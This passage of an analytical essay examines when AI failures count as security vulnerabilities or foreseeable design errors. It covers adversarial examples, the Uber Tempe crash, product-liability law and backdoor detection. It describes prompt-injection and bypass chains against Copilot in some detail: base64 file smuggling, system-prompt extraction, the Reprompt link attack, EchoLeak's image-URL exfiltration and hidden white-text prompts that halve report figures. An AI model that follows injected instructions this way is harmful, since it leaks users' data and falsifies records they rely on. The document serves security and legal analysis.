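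Spring and colleagues also tried to score the flaw on the standard severity scale, which rates the reasonable worst case from 0 to 10. An attacker might be able to force a wrong label over a network, automatically, without logging in and without any action by the user. The wrong label could then make a car crash. Even with no loss of confidentiality, the flaw scored 10.0, the maximum. They thought this probably showed a problem with the scale, because an algorithm can be built into almost anything, so its worst case has no natural limit.

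Assigning vulnerability identifiers to trained models instead of algorithms would give operators more useful advice. One example was a printed T-shirt that stopped two published object detectors from recognising its wearer as a person. An operator who knows about the shirt can switch to infrared cameras, because a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed one, or require everyone on the site to wear a uniform. But every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every released system would have had an identifier for an unfixed vulnerability.

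Spring and colleagues made no firm recommendation for or against numbering such weaknesses, but they insisted that a weakness depends on its surroundings. Buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities before aeroplanes existed, and stickers on stop signs were not a problem for classifiers until classifiers were used to drive cars. This seems right, and it counts against treating the whole class of weaknesses as one vulnerability. The classifiers in a car and a photo album may share the same mathematical property, but a stranger has a reason to exploit it only in the car.

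### Is an adversarial example a mistake?

Calling these responses a flaw assumes that the model has got something wrong. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that in an important sense it has not. A *feature* in their account is any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

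E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E stands for the average over images. The feature is *robustly* useful if it still agrees on average after an adversary has made the worst small change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Ilyas and colleagues claim that ordinary photographs contain many features that predict the class but can be reversed by a change too small for a person to notice. Training rewards a network for accuracy, so the network uses these features.

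To test this, they took a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes and chose a new class for each picture at random. They altered each picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to the new class, then gave it that label. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled; a dog might be labelled "cat", for example. They trained a fresh network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

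Because the classes were chosen at random, some pictures got a label that matched what they visibly showed, and the network could have learned from those. In another version, Ilyas and colleagues always used the next class on the list, so that everything a person could see pointed to a wrong answer. The new network still classified 43.7% of normal photographs correctly. It can only have learned this from the small alterations, so those must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of the class.

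On this view the weakness results from the data and the training objective, and there is no faulty part to remove. The network met the objective its developer set. The expectation that it would ignore patterns invisible to people is a human preference that nobody put into the loss function, so it is another unwritten policy.

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning*, the philosopher Buckner (2020) argues that if the patterns predict the class, a network that responds to them may be detecting something real that people cannot see. In fields such as protein folding, that might be exactly what scientists want. The patterns could also be *artefacts*, which come from the way an instrument processes its input, as lens flare does in a photograph. Some artefacts are useful. The shift in pitch of a passing siren misleads anyone who takes it for a change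 in the siren itself, but someone who understands the cause can use it to work out the vehicle's speed. Buckner concludes that researchers need a theory of which artefacts deep networks produce before they can say which responses are errors.

Later work supports a mixed answer. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but did not carry over to others. Networks trained on relabelled versions of these examples learned nothing useful about normal photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such examples exist alongside the kind they had described. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether the fragile patterns also help networks that learn from pictures without labels. The patterns were far less useful to those networks, so they look more like shortcuts that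 suit one method of training than general features of cats and dogs.

There may be good statistical grounds for a network to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, but a person with a sticker can still choose when it does so. The weakness counts as a vulnerability because of that control. The question of whether the network's answer is statistically justified matters more for blame, since it is harder to accuse a developer of a mistake when the training worked as designed.

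### The reports that Microsoft rejected

Companies face the same problem with language models every week. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, reads a user's messages and files and answers questions about them. In January 2026 the security engineer John Russell said he had found four vulnerabilities in Copilot and Microsoft had rejected them all. According to Mynavi News, BleepingComputer published the first press report on 6 January.

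According to TecnetOne, a security firm, Russell's reports covered the following behaviours:

- Direct and indirect prompt injection could make Copilot reveal its *system prompt*, the hidden instructions that its developer gives it before the user types anything.
- Copilot refused to accept certain types of file, but a user could convert a forbidden file to base64, a way of writing any data as ordinary letters and digits, and paste it in as text. Copilot could then rebuild and analyse the file.
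- A user could run commands inside the isolated Linux environment in which Copilot does some of its work.

Microsoft applied its published criteria. It replied that a report can fall outside them if, for example, nobody crossed a security boundary, the effect stayed within the reporter's own environment, or the leaked information needs no special privilege to see. In Russell's tests, nobody had reached another person's data or gained new powers.

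Russell answered that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs. He argued that if one assistant can block them, failing to do so can't be an unavoidable limit of language models, and Microsoft must have validated its inputs badly. Others held that models cannot reliably separate instructions from data, so some behaviour of this kind is inherent in the technology. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, says that exposure of the system prompt is not in itself a vulnerability, but becomes one if the prompt contains secrets or the developer relies on it to enforce security.

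Russell's comparison is good evidence that Microsoft could have done better, but it does not rebut Microsoft's stated reason, which was that no one had crossed a boundary. The argument from the limits of the technology is also weaker than it looks, because an attacker can use even an unavoidable flaw to rob somebody.

The file restriction is the hardest of the reports to judge because an outsider can't tell its purpose from Copilot's behaviour alone. Russell's base64 workaround defeated a security control if the restriction was meant to keep dangerous files away from Microsoft's servers, but it only exposed an inconsistency in a feature if Copilot merely didn't support those formats.

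Microsoft did act on another report that month, about an attack called Reprompt that the security firm Varonis found and The Hacker News covered in *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). The attacker sent the victim a genuine Copilot link with an instruction hidden in the address. One click made the victim's own Copilot session carry out the instruction. Copilot's protection against leaks covered only the initial request, so the instruction told it to do everything twice. The attacker's server then kept sending new questions, such as where the victim lived, even after the victim had closed the chat. Microsoft fixed the problem, which did not affect its business version. Reprompt relied on the same confusion between instructions and data as some of Russell's reports, but it let a stranger obtain somebody else's information.

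### EchoLeak

The standard example of a prompt injection that everyone accepts as a vulnerability is older than the Russell dispute. In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed a way to steal confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version, by sending an email, without the recipient having to click on anything. *EchoLeak* (2025) calls it the first known case in which a prompt injection led to concrete data theft from an AI system in real use.

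The attack chained several weaknesses together. The email contained instructions worded to get past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts. When Copilot later drew on the mailbox, it read the email and followed the instructions to find sensitive material and put it into the web address of an image. Copilot normally removed suspicious links, but it missed those written in a less common way. When the user's browser tried to load the image, it sent the address, including the stolen data, through a Microsoft Teams service that the page was allowed to contact.

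Microsoft gave EchoLeak the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and describes it as fixed. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft tried to fix it in April and found further problems in May. Adir Gruss of Aim Security blamed basic design flaws of a kind that had troubled software for decades. If he is right, EchoLeak might also count as a foreseeable design error.

Further cases followed the same pattern. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes CoSnitch, which Varonis discovered by asking Copilot about itself. CoSnitch combined malicious links with false entries in Copilot's long-term memory, and the flaw received the identifier CVE-2026-24301 in August 2026. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 5 December 2026) reports three more ways to steal data without a click, collectively named ReLeak.

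### A flaw that may never go away

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in December 2025 that repairs like these do not fix the underlying problem. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* compares prompt injection with an old attack on databases. A website might build a database command by pasting in whatever a customer types. If the customer types database code instead of a name, the database runs it. Programmers solved this with *parameterised queries*, which send the command and the customer's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

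A language model does not inherently separate instructions from data. The developer's instructions, the user's question and a stranger's email all reach it as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the email as data or train the model to give their own instructions priority, but the NCSC regards such measures as attempts to impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

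Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* quotes the agency's warning that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection attacks on databases can be. The NCSC prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A *confused deputy* is a program that a less privileged person tricks into using its special powers on their behalf. A programmer can fix this confusion in ordinary software, but with a language model it is safer to assume that the model will sometimes be confused and to limit what it can then do. The Record reports that the NCSC pointed to one proposed design of this kind, whose creator admitted that it would "massively limit" what AI agents can do.

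This argument changes what an identifier can refer to. Nobody can fix "prompt injection in Copilot" as a single flaw, but Microsoft could block the route that EchoLeak took through an email, a link and an image. This probably explains why particular attack chains receive identifiers while the general weakness does not. The CVE rules are consistent with this explanation, since they treat flaws as separate when a developer can fix each independently.

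The drawback is that a new chain may appear soon after the last one is closed. In March 2026 the researcher Håkon Måløy reported to Microsoft that hidden text in a Word document could make Copilot alter figures in a new report. Microsoft first blocked the original wording and later moved Copilot to a newer model, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026). Måløy said that the full attack, with changed instructions, worked on the next model within a day. He published his findings in July, while the weakness was still open.

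### What companies pay for

A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a flaw. For many AI products, the bounty rules are the closest thing to a written security policy, but a report that earns no reward can still describe a real vulnerability.

Microsoft (2023) announced a severity table for AI systems in August 2023. In the version of late 2024, Microsoft rates a prompt injection by its result:

| What the attacker can do | Does the victim have to act? | Rating |
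|---|---|---|
| Take another user's data, or use that user's privileges | No | Critical |
| Take another user's data, or use that user's privileges | Yes, for example by clicking | Important |
| Influence what the model writes, and nothing more | Either | Content-related issue, assessed separately |
| Extract the system prompt | Either | Not in scope |

By these criteria, EchoLeak is critical, Reprompt is important, and Russell's extraction of the system prompt does not qualify. The first three rows of ratings apply equally to adversarial examples. A wrong label alone is therefore a content issue in Microsoft's table, even though it could be serious in a car. Microsoft engineers had noticed this difficulty earlier, when Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote in guidance for sorting reports that adversarial inputs breach the integrity of the model's input but need not give anyone improper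 access.

Microsoft's November 2024 bounty rules offered $4,000 to $30,000 for critical and important flaws in Copilot. They excluded injections that affect only the attacker. They also generally excluded flaws already known to the security community and types of flaw for which Microsoft was still seeking a broad remedy. That makes sense for a company that does not want to pay repeatedly for the same discovery, but it means a reporter can receive nothing for identifying a well-known weakness that remains unsolved.

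GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has the most specific rules. Its programme, as of November 2026, requires evidence that hostile text made the coding assistant reach a repository, secret or network resource outside its assigned project, or make changes that bypassed the project's required review. Showing only that the text can steer the assistant is not enough. If a user accepts a suggestion that a hidden instruction produced, GitHub treats the outcome as the user's decision. That is reasonable when the user can read and understand the change, but less convincing when the change is long and the hostile instruction was invisible.

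Google made a similar distinction when it opened a separate bounty programme for AI products in October 2025. It pays for a prompt injection that makes a smart home unlock a door or sends a summary of a victim's email to an attacker, but it directs complaints about a model's content to other channels. OpenAI's programme launched in April 2023 and from the start excluded what models write, unless the reporter could demonstrate a security impact on an OpenAI service.

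OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless offered to pay for jailbreaks, which the usual test would reject. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer has forbidden. The person who writes it is normally the only user involved, and no other customer loses data. In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would defeat its safeguards across many questions about dangerous weapons. Two months later OpenAI offered the same amount for one that defeated the biology safeguards of its ChatGPT agent. The possible victims are members of the public, so the companies had set themselves a policy that protects people outside the conversation.

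### Shared criteria and conflicts

In making these decisions, reviewers generally ask whether an attacker can cause the behaviour on purpose, whether it harms someone other than the attacker, and whether it gives the attacker data or powers that the system was supposed to withhold. They also want a demonstration that someone else can repeat. How much the victim has to do affects the severity more than it affects whether the weakness counts as a vulnerability. A weakness that meets all of these conditions tends to get an identifier, or at least a fix, even if nobody can remove its cause.

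One disagreement is over the extraction of system prompts. Microsoft leaves it out of scope, while 0DIN, a bounty programme for generative AI that Mozilla started, treats it as a breach of confidentiality that could expose an organisation's strategy or methods. Neither position is clearly wrong, because the same leak would violate the policy of a company that regards its prompt as a trade secret but not the policy of one that expects users to read it.

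Reviewers also disagree about how general a vulnerability can be. CERT/CC published a note about an entire training method, and Måløy argues that blocking one wording after another leaves the underlying weakness untouched. Vendors prefer to assign numbers to particular attack chains that they can close. A list of closed chains shows that repairs happened, but it can make a product look safer than it is because it omits the weakness that produced them all. What a vendor owes its customers while such a known weakness remains is partly a legal question.

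Microsoft's table and the CVE definition conflict most sharply over output that is wrong but leaks nothing. In Måløy's demonstration, Copilot halved every financial figure in a report without telling the user. It also copied the hostile instructions into the finished file in small white letters, which Word hides from readers but passes on to the model. When Måløy used that file as the source for the next quarter's report, Copilot halved those figures too, although the original malicious document was gone. Each step needed a person to start a new draft or edit. Under Microsoft's table, this seems to be a content-related issue because nobody stole anything. But someone outside the company had changed figures that its staff would rely on, which is clearly a loss of integrity under the CVE definition.

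Microsoft confirmed the behaviour and tried twice to stop it, but The Hacker News found no CVE identifier or separate security notice. Under the CVE rules, if a company declines to assign an identifier to a flaw that is already public, or does not answer within 72 hours, a higher body in the programme must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability.

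## When is a failure a foreseeable design error?

A weakness can count as a vulnerability even if nobody could have predicted it, but calling a failure a foreseeable design error means criticising the developer for the choice behind it and for not foreseeing the result. Courts have argued over both points for decades in cases about ordinary products such as vending machines. European lawmakers have recently extended their rules on defective products to software.

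### Bad design and bad execution

US law distinguishes a manufacturing defect, where an item departs from its maker's design, from a design defect, where the item matches the design but the design is poor. A car has a manufacturing defect if a worker fitted its brake hose loosely, and a design defect if the whole model has hoses that are too thin. The maker is liable for a manufacturing defect however careful its quality control was, but courts generally judge a design by whether it was reasonable.

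The same distinction applies to machine learning. Suppose the plan for a road-sign classifier calls for shrinking every photograph to one size. If a programming mistake makes the program crop the photographs instead, that is an error of execution. It is a design error if the program follows the plan but the plan doesn't account for signs with stickers on them.

A failure caused by a wrong objective is a design error. A standard loss function penalizes all wrong labels equally, so mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign adds no more to the loss than confusing two harmless signs, although it is much more dangerous on the road.

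Unrepresentative data can result from a design error or from a failure to carry out the design. For example, a data set with only daytime photographs reflects a design error if nobody thought to ask for night-time ones, but not if the plan called for them and the supplier left them out. A well-known classifier, mentioned in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020), was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to detect snow, even though its code had no fault that a programmer could have corrected.

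A missing safeguard is a design error if the plan never included it, and an execution error if the plan required it but somebody left it out or switched it off.

Poisoned data is hard to classify. The finished model departs from what the developer intended, so the poison resembles a manufacturing defect. But the developer chose to buy data from a stranger without checking it, which looks like bad design. McGraw and colleagues divide their ten most serious risks into those that come from attackers and those that come from well-meaning engineers' mistakes, but add that attackers can exploit those mistakes too.

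### Foreseen, foreseeable and conceivable

A failure is a foreseeable design error if a careful developer would have foreseen it. A memo or test result can prove that the actual developer foresaw it, but the label doesn't require this, because ignorance is no defence. A failure doesn't qualify just because someone could have imagined it.

American courts make the same distinction when people misuse products. The *In Compliance Magazine* article *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?* quotes one court's remark that reasonable foresight does not extend to "the far reaches of pessimistic imagination". Courts have found it foreseeable that a baby would drink furniture polish from a bright red container that looked like a soft drink, and unforeseeable that someone would throw a beer bottle at a utility pole. They have ruled both ways in cases where a young person rocked a vending machine until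 it fell and killed them.

Whether a failure was foreseeable depends largely on how specifically it is described. Hardly anyone could have predicted that a particular yellow sticker would appear on a particular stop sign, but everyone knows that signs get stickers and that classifiers are sometimes wrong. A sensible level of detail is the one at which a precaution would have worked. A developer who had tested the classifier on many kinds of marked signs would probably have found the weakness without guessing the sticker's colour, so it is fair to ask only whether marked signs were foreseeable.

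*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) considers lawyers who file court papers containing citations that a language model made up. It argues that such fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk because it follows in a calculable way from the model's architecture and input. This argument is persuasive about fabrication in general, and it supports the paper's main conclusion that the lawyer who signs the filing remains responsible for it. It is weaker evidence that a vendor should have prevented any particular false citation, because a vendor can know that a model will sometimes invent things without knowing when it will do so or how to stop it.

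### Reasonable alternative design

The main American statement of the law on defective products is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which the American Law Institute published in 1998. It is a summary by legal experts rather than a statute, but judges often follow it. Under section 2(b), as quoted in FindLaw's *The 3rd Restatement of Torts*, a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks of harm, and leaving out the alternative makes the product "not reasonably safe".

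Twerski and Henderson (2009) report in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* that in most US states a design claim reaches a jury only if the injured person offers plausible proof of a better design. They drafted the Restatement, so they have a stake in their conclusion that they "got it right the first time".

Courts compare a product with a safer version of the same kind of product, rather than asking whether the whole category does more harm than good. A general weakness, such as the susceptibility of nearly all neural networks to adversarial examples, therefore won't normally make every classifier defective. Someone has to show what the particular developer could have done differently, such as training on marked signs or checking the camera against a map.

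Twerski and Henderson based their wording on a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty to take a precaution depended on its burden B, the probability P of an accident without it, and the size L of the resulting loss. The owner is negligent for leaving it out if

B < P × L

Take some invented figures. A firm is about to sell a sign classifier for 10,000 cars. It estimates a 5% chance that a marked stop sign will cause a serious crash during the cars' lifetime, and puts the cost of such a crash at $12 million. Photographing marked signs and retraining would cost $300,000 and lower the chance to 1%. Because this precaution removes only part of the risk, the right figure for P is the reduction:

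(0.05 − 0.01) × $12,000,000 = $480,000

Retraining costs less than it saves, so a firm that skips it is negligent. Suppose an extra sensor, at $200 per car or $2 million in all, would lower the remaining chance from 1% to 0.1%. It would save 0.009 × $12,000,000 = $108,000, so the firm can reasonably leave it out.

The answer depends on an accurate estimate of P. If the original chance was 2% and retraining would have lowered it to 0.4%, the saving falls to $192,000 and skipping the retraining becomes reasonable too. A developer with a new kind of product has few accident records to estimate P from. Attackers make the estimate even harder, because P can rise suddenly when somebody publishes an easy method of attack, even if the model hasn't changed.

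*Operational Agency* (2026) applies the formula to AI safeguards. B is the cost of measures such as content filters and human oversight, and choosing a safeguard that is easy to get around counts as unreasonable if a sturdier one was feasible. The paper also proposes using the AI system's own predictions and stored knowledge as evidence of what harm was foreseeable. This last step seems too quick, because a language model may be able to describe a danger when asked even if a careful developer would not have thought to ask.

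Clune (2024) argues against the Restatement's test and for an older one, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than ordinary consumers expect. Clune objects that the Restatement makes design claims little different from negligence claims and lets judges dismiss cases before a jury can weigh the facts. Twerski and Henderson reply that a jury judging by expectations alone could make a firm pay for an accident that no affordable redesign would have prevented. Their point is strong for a lawnmower, since experts can compare different blade guards. But a person injured by a trained model may have no access to its weights or data, which makes it hard to propose a specific alternative design.

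*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) raises a related worry that fault may be impossible to find in an opaque system. It suggests treating AI systems the way courts treat manufacturing defects, imposing liability whether or not anyone was careless. This might compensate victims better, but it would not show that a failure was foreseeable, because nobody would have to decide whether it was.

American courts have also not settled whether this body of law covers software like a chatbot. In *Nazario v. ByteDance*, a New York trial court let claims about an algorithm's design survive an early motion to dismiss. In October 2026, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

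### Misuse and defects in European law

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" before anyone is hurt. It defines such misuse as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, the provider of a hospital program meant to advise doctors should consider that a nurse on a busy night may follow the advice without asking a doctor.

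The Act's separate article on cybersecurity requires high-risk systems to have suitable protection against threats such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. A provider would therefore struggle to argue that either was unforeseeable. Cars fall largely outside these duties because the EU regulates them through separate vehicle legislation. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Italy has made it a crime to leave out mandatory safeguards on a high-risk system where this endangers life or safety.

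The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) covers compensation for harm caused by defective products, and it expressly treats software as a product. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless or should have known about the defect. Defects therefore include more than foreseeable design errors, and a court can order compensation without deciding whether the failure was one.

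Foreseeability matters again in the maker's defence. A maker escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when the product went on the market or while the maker still controlled it. Under the recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the maker actually knew. If an accessible but obscure conference paper had described the sticker problem, an American jury might accept that a careful developer would have missed the paper, but the defence would probably fail under the directive. Member states may remove the defence for certain products.

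If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume the defect once the claimant shows that it is likely, although the maker can rebut the presumption. The recitals name machine learning as an example of such complexity. A maker also remains liable for a defect that arises after the sale from software under its control, including one caused by a missing security update.

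Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. So a company whose confidential files leaked from Copilot through EchoLeak, or whose accounts contained figures that Copilot had halved, would need another legal basis for a claim.

The new rules cover products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to apply to earlier products, so both will apply for about ten years. National governments were supposed to have their own laws ready by the same date, but Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described Spain as still at an early stage in late October. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).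 Separate liability rules for AI may yet follow. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a split in the European Parliament over whether to revive them.

### Why an attack need not excuse the maker

In the EU, the directive largely prevents developers from answering a complaint by blaming the attacker, as they often do. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the maker's liability to the injured person is not reduced. The recitals give the example of a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The maker's liability can be reduced if the injured person was at fault, for instance by failing to install an update that would have prevented the harm.

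Consumer protection isn't the only good reason for this rule. People buy locks to keep thieves out, so a locksmith whose lock opens with a hairpin can't blame the thief. Likewise, a developer can't blame the attacker for a kind of attack that a careful developer would have guarded against. Prompt injection is now so well known that a developer who gives an assistant access to private email has to expect it.

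The attack doesn't prove a defect either. The directive's example of a defect is a vulnerability that makes the product less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and a determined attacker may defeat a product that met that standard.

American law is less settled. Makers can be liable for foreseeable misuse, and courts have treated workers disabling a machine's safety devices as foreseeable. Deliberate crime by a third party is a harder case. OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing, as Field reports, that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. Similar arguments have arisen over Microsoft's chatbot Tay and in California's suit against OpenAI.

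### Evidence of what was foreseeable

Five kinds of evidence come up most often, and each can mislead:

- **Published research.** After Gu and colleagues' work in 2017, a developer could hardly say that poisoned training data was unheard of. Laboratory results may not carry over to real products, though. Most of the published sticker attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars did nothing.
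- **Internal tests.** A failed test that the firm ignored is the best evidence of all, because it shows that somebody actually knew. Unfortunately it also means that the firms that test most produce the most evidence against themselves. In Compliance Magazine warns manufacturers that merely listing a hazard in a risk assessment could look like an admission that it was foreseeable, though it still advises them to include a hazard if in doubt.
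- **Earlier incidents.** A single strange accident may not be enough to put a maker on notice, but several of the same kind usually are. A long record without incidents helps the maker. For a product that has been on sale for a month, it means little.
- **Warnings.** A letter from a researcher who describes the exact weakness counts for far more than a general statement that AI can be dangerous.
- **Competitors' safeguards.** If a rival already uses a precaution, it is feasible and probably affordable. John Russell used this argument when he pointed out that Claude refused the inputs that Copilot accepted. The Restatement treats industry practice as relevant but not decisive, since a whole industry can be careless. Under the EU directive, a better product on the market is not enough by itself to make another one defective.

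Improvements that a firm makes after an accident show that a safer design was possible. They do not necessarily show that the failure was foreseeable, because the accident itself may have revealed the need for them.

People who judge a failure already know that it happened, and this knowledge affects their judgement even when they try to be fair, an effect called hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave students a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. Students told that the Gurkhas had won rated that outcome at 38%, compared with 21% among those who did not know the result. In later experiments, Fischhoff asked people to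 answer as if they did not know the outcome, or to guess what others without that knowledge had said, and they still overestimated how predictable it had been.

An error of this size can reverse a verdict. In the invented Hand calculation, skipping the retraining was reasonable when the chance of a crash was 2% and negligent when it was 5%. An investigator who has just seen photographs of the crash could easily believe the chance was 5%.

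The best protection against hindsight bias is to rely on documents written before the failure, and to compare the danger with the other risks they listed. The developer should have acted if the danger was one of three with a high rating, but even a careful firm might have missed it among three hundred that all looked equally remote. Hindsight bias is a reason to check the evidence, but it should not become a standard excuse for developers, who have a motive to remember the danger as unforeseeable.

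### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's recorded data to reconstruct what its software had done. The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object and used the label to predict where the object would go.

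| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way | Radar detected Herzberg |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between stationary and along the next lane | Continued |
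| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Continued |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |

The human operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

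The car had plenty of time to stop. At first detection it was more than 100 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 metres per second. Even at Uber's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed only about 29 metres to stop (v²/2a = 20²/14).

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, its design did not account for people crossing the road away from a crossing. It gave pedestrians in such places no expected destination, although it could predict their path from their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. But whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Herzberg's label changed repeatedly, so the software could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road.

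When the software did recognise the emergency, another design choice delayed emergency braking by one second. Uber had programmed the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After that second, the car would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

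Uber relied on the operator to step in, but the operator was streaming a television show on a phone. The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Uber had cameras that could have revealed such habits but rarely checked the recordings. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, while its competitor Cruise used two.

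The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road and the automated system because the phone was a distraction. It said Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising operators ineffectively and lacking measures against their growing complacency, all of which resulted from a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's oversight of testing was weak.

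By the tests above, this was a foreseeable design error. The system reported no faults and behaved as Uber had designed it. People cross roads in the wrong place in every city, and Tempe had put up four signs at this spot telling them not to. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the "anticipated" risk of its system's limitations, which suggests Uber had foreseen failures of this general kind and relied on the operator to catch them.

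Some of the evidence favours Uber. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in its programme, 33 involved another vehicle hitting the test car, and none resembled this one. The ten-year crash record for that stretch of road listed no injured pedestrians. It is therefore understandable that Uber did not expect a death there, but this hardly excuses designing software for city streets without allowing for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

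Safer alternatives also existed. The Volvo that Uber had converted came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and both companies said the two systems could not simply run together, because their radars might interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber found a way to make Volvo's braking available. It also changed its software to keep an object's history when the label changes, and told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

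Those improvements came after the crash, so hindsight may make them look more obvious than they were. That concern doesn't apply to a second operator, because Uber had been using one only months before. Keeping the second operator would have cost a salary, and the NTSB found that removing that person took away a layer of protection and gave the remaining operator more to do. There was therefore still a design error despite the operator's inattention, because Uber had made one person's attention the main safeguard against its software's mistakes.

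## Can examining a model show whether a backdoor was planted?

Investigators could explain the Tempe crash because the car had recorded what its software did and programmers had written the rules the software followed. Someone who suspects that a trained model contains a backdoor often has only the model. They can read its weights, which come with no explanation, and run it on inputs of their choice. They may mistake an ordinary weakness for a planted backdoor, or clear a model that somebody has tampered with.

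### Triggers that nobody planted

A common way to look for a backdoor is *trigger inversion*, which works backwards from the misbehaviour to an input change that causes it. The examiner picks a target label t and searches for a transformation T that makes the network F give that label to as many inputs as possible, while keeping the change small:

minimise over T: average of L(F(T(xᵢ)), t) + λ · size(T)

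L is the loss function, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises large changes. If a small change works on nearly every input, the examiner has found a trigger.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, ran searches of this kind on 56 models from public sources, mostly image classifiers. They used 20 published backdoor attacks as a guide to the forms a trigger can take, such as patches, colour filters and inserted words. They found 315 natural backdoors, at least one in every model. In one well-known image network, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels caused the network to assign 93.82% of the 50,000 pictures in a standard test set to a single class. In a model that rated film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the rating of 90% of the test reviews.

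The weaknesses came mainly from what the training data happened to contain, and partly from the models' architecture and how they were trained. Retraining could remove them while lowering accuracy by less than 2%.

Scanners that other researchers had built for planted backdoors found at most 65 of these weaknesses. The comparison favors Tao and colleagues' own detectors, which look for more kinds of trigger. Still, each of the 65 was a real, exploitable weakness, and anyone who took it as proof of sabotage would have falsely accused the supplier.

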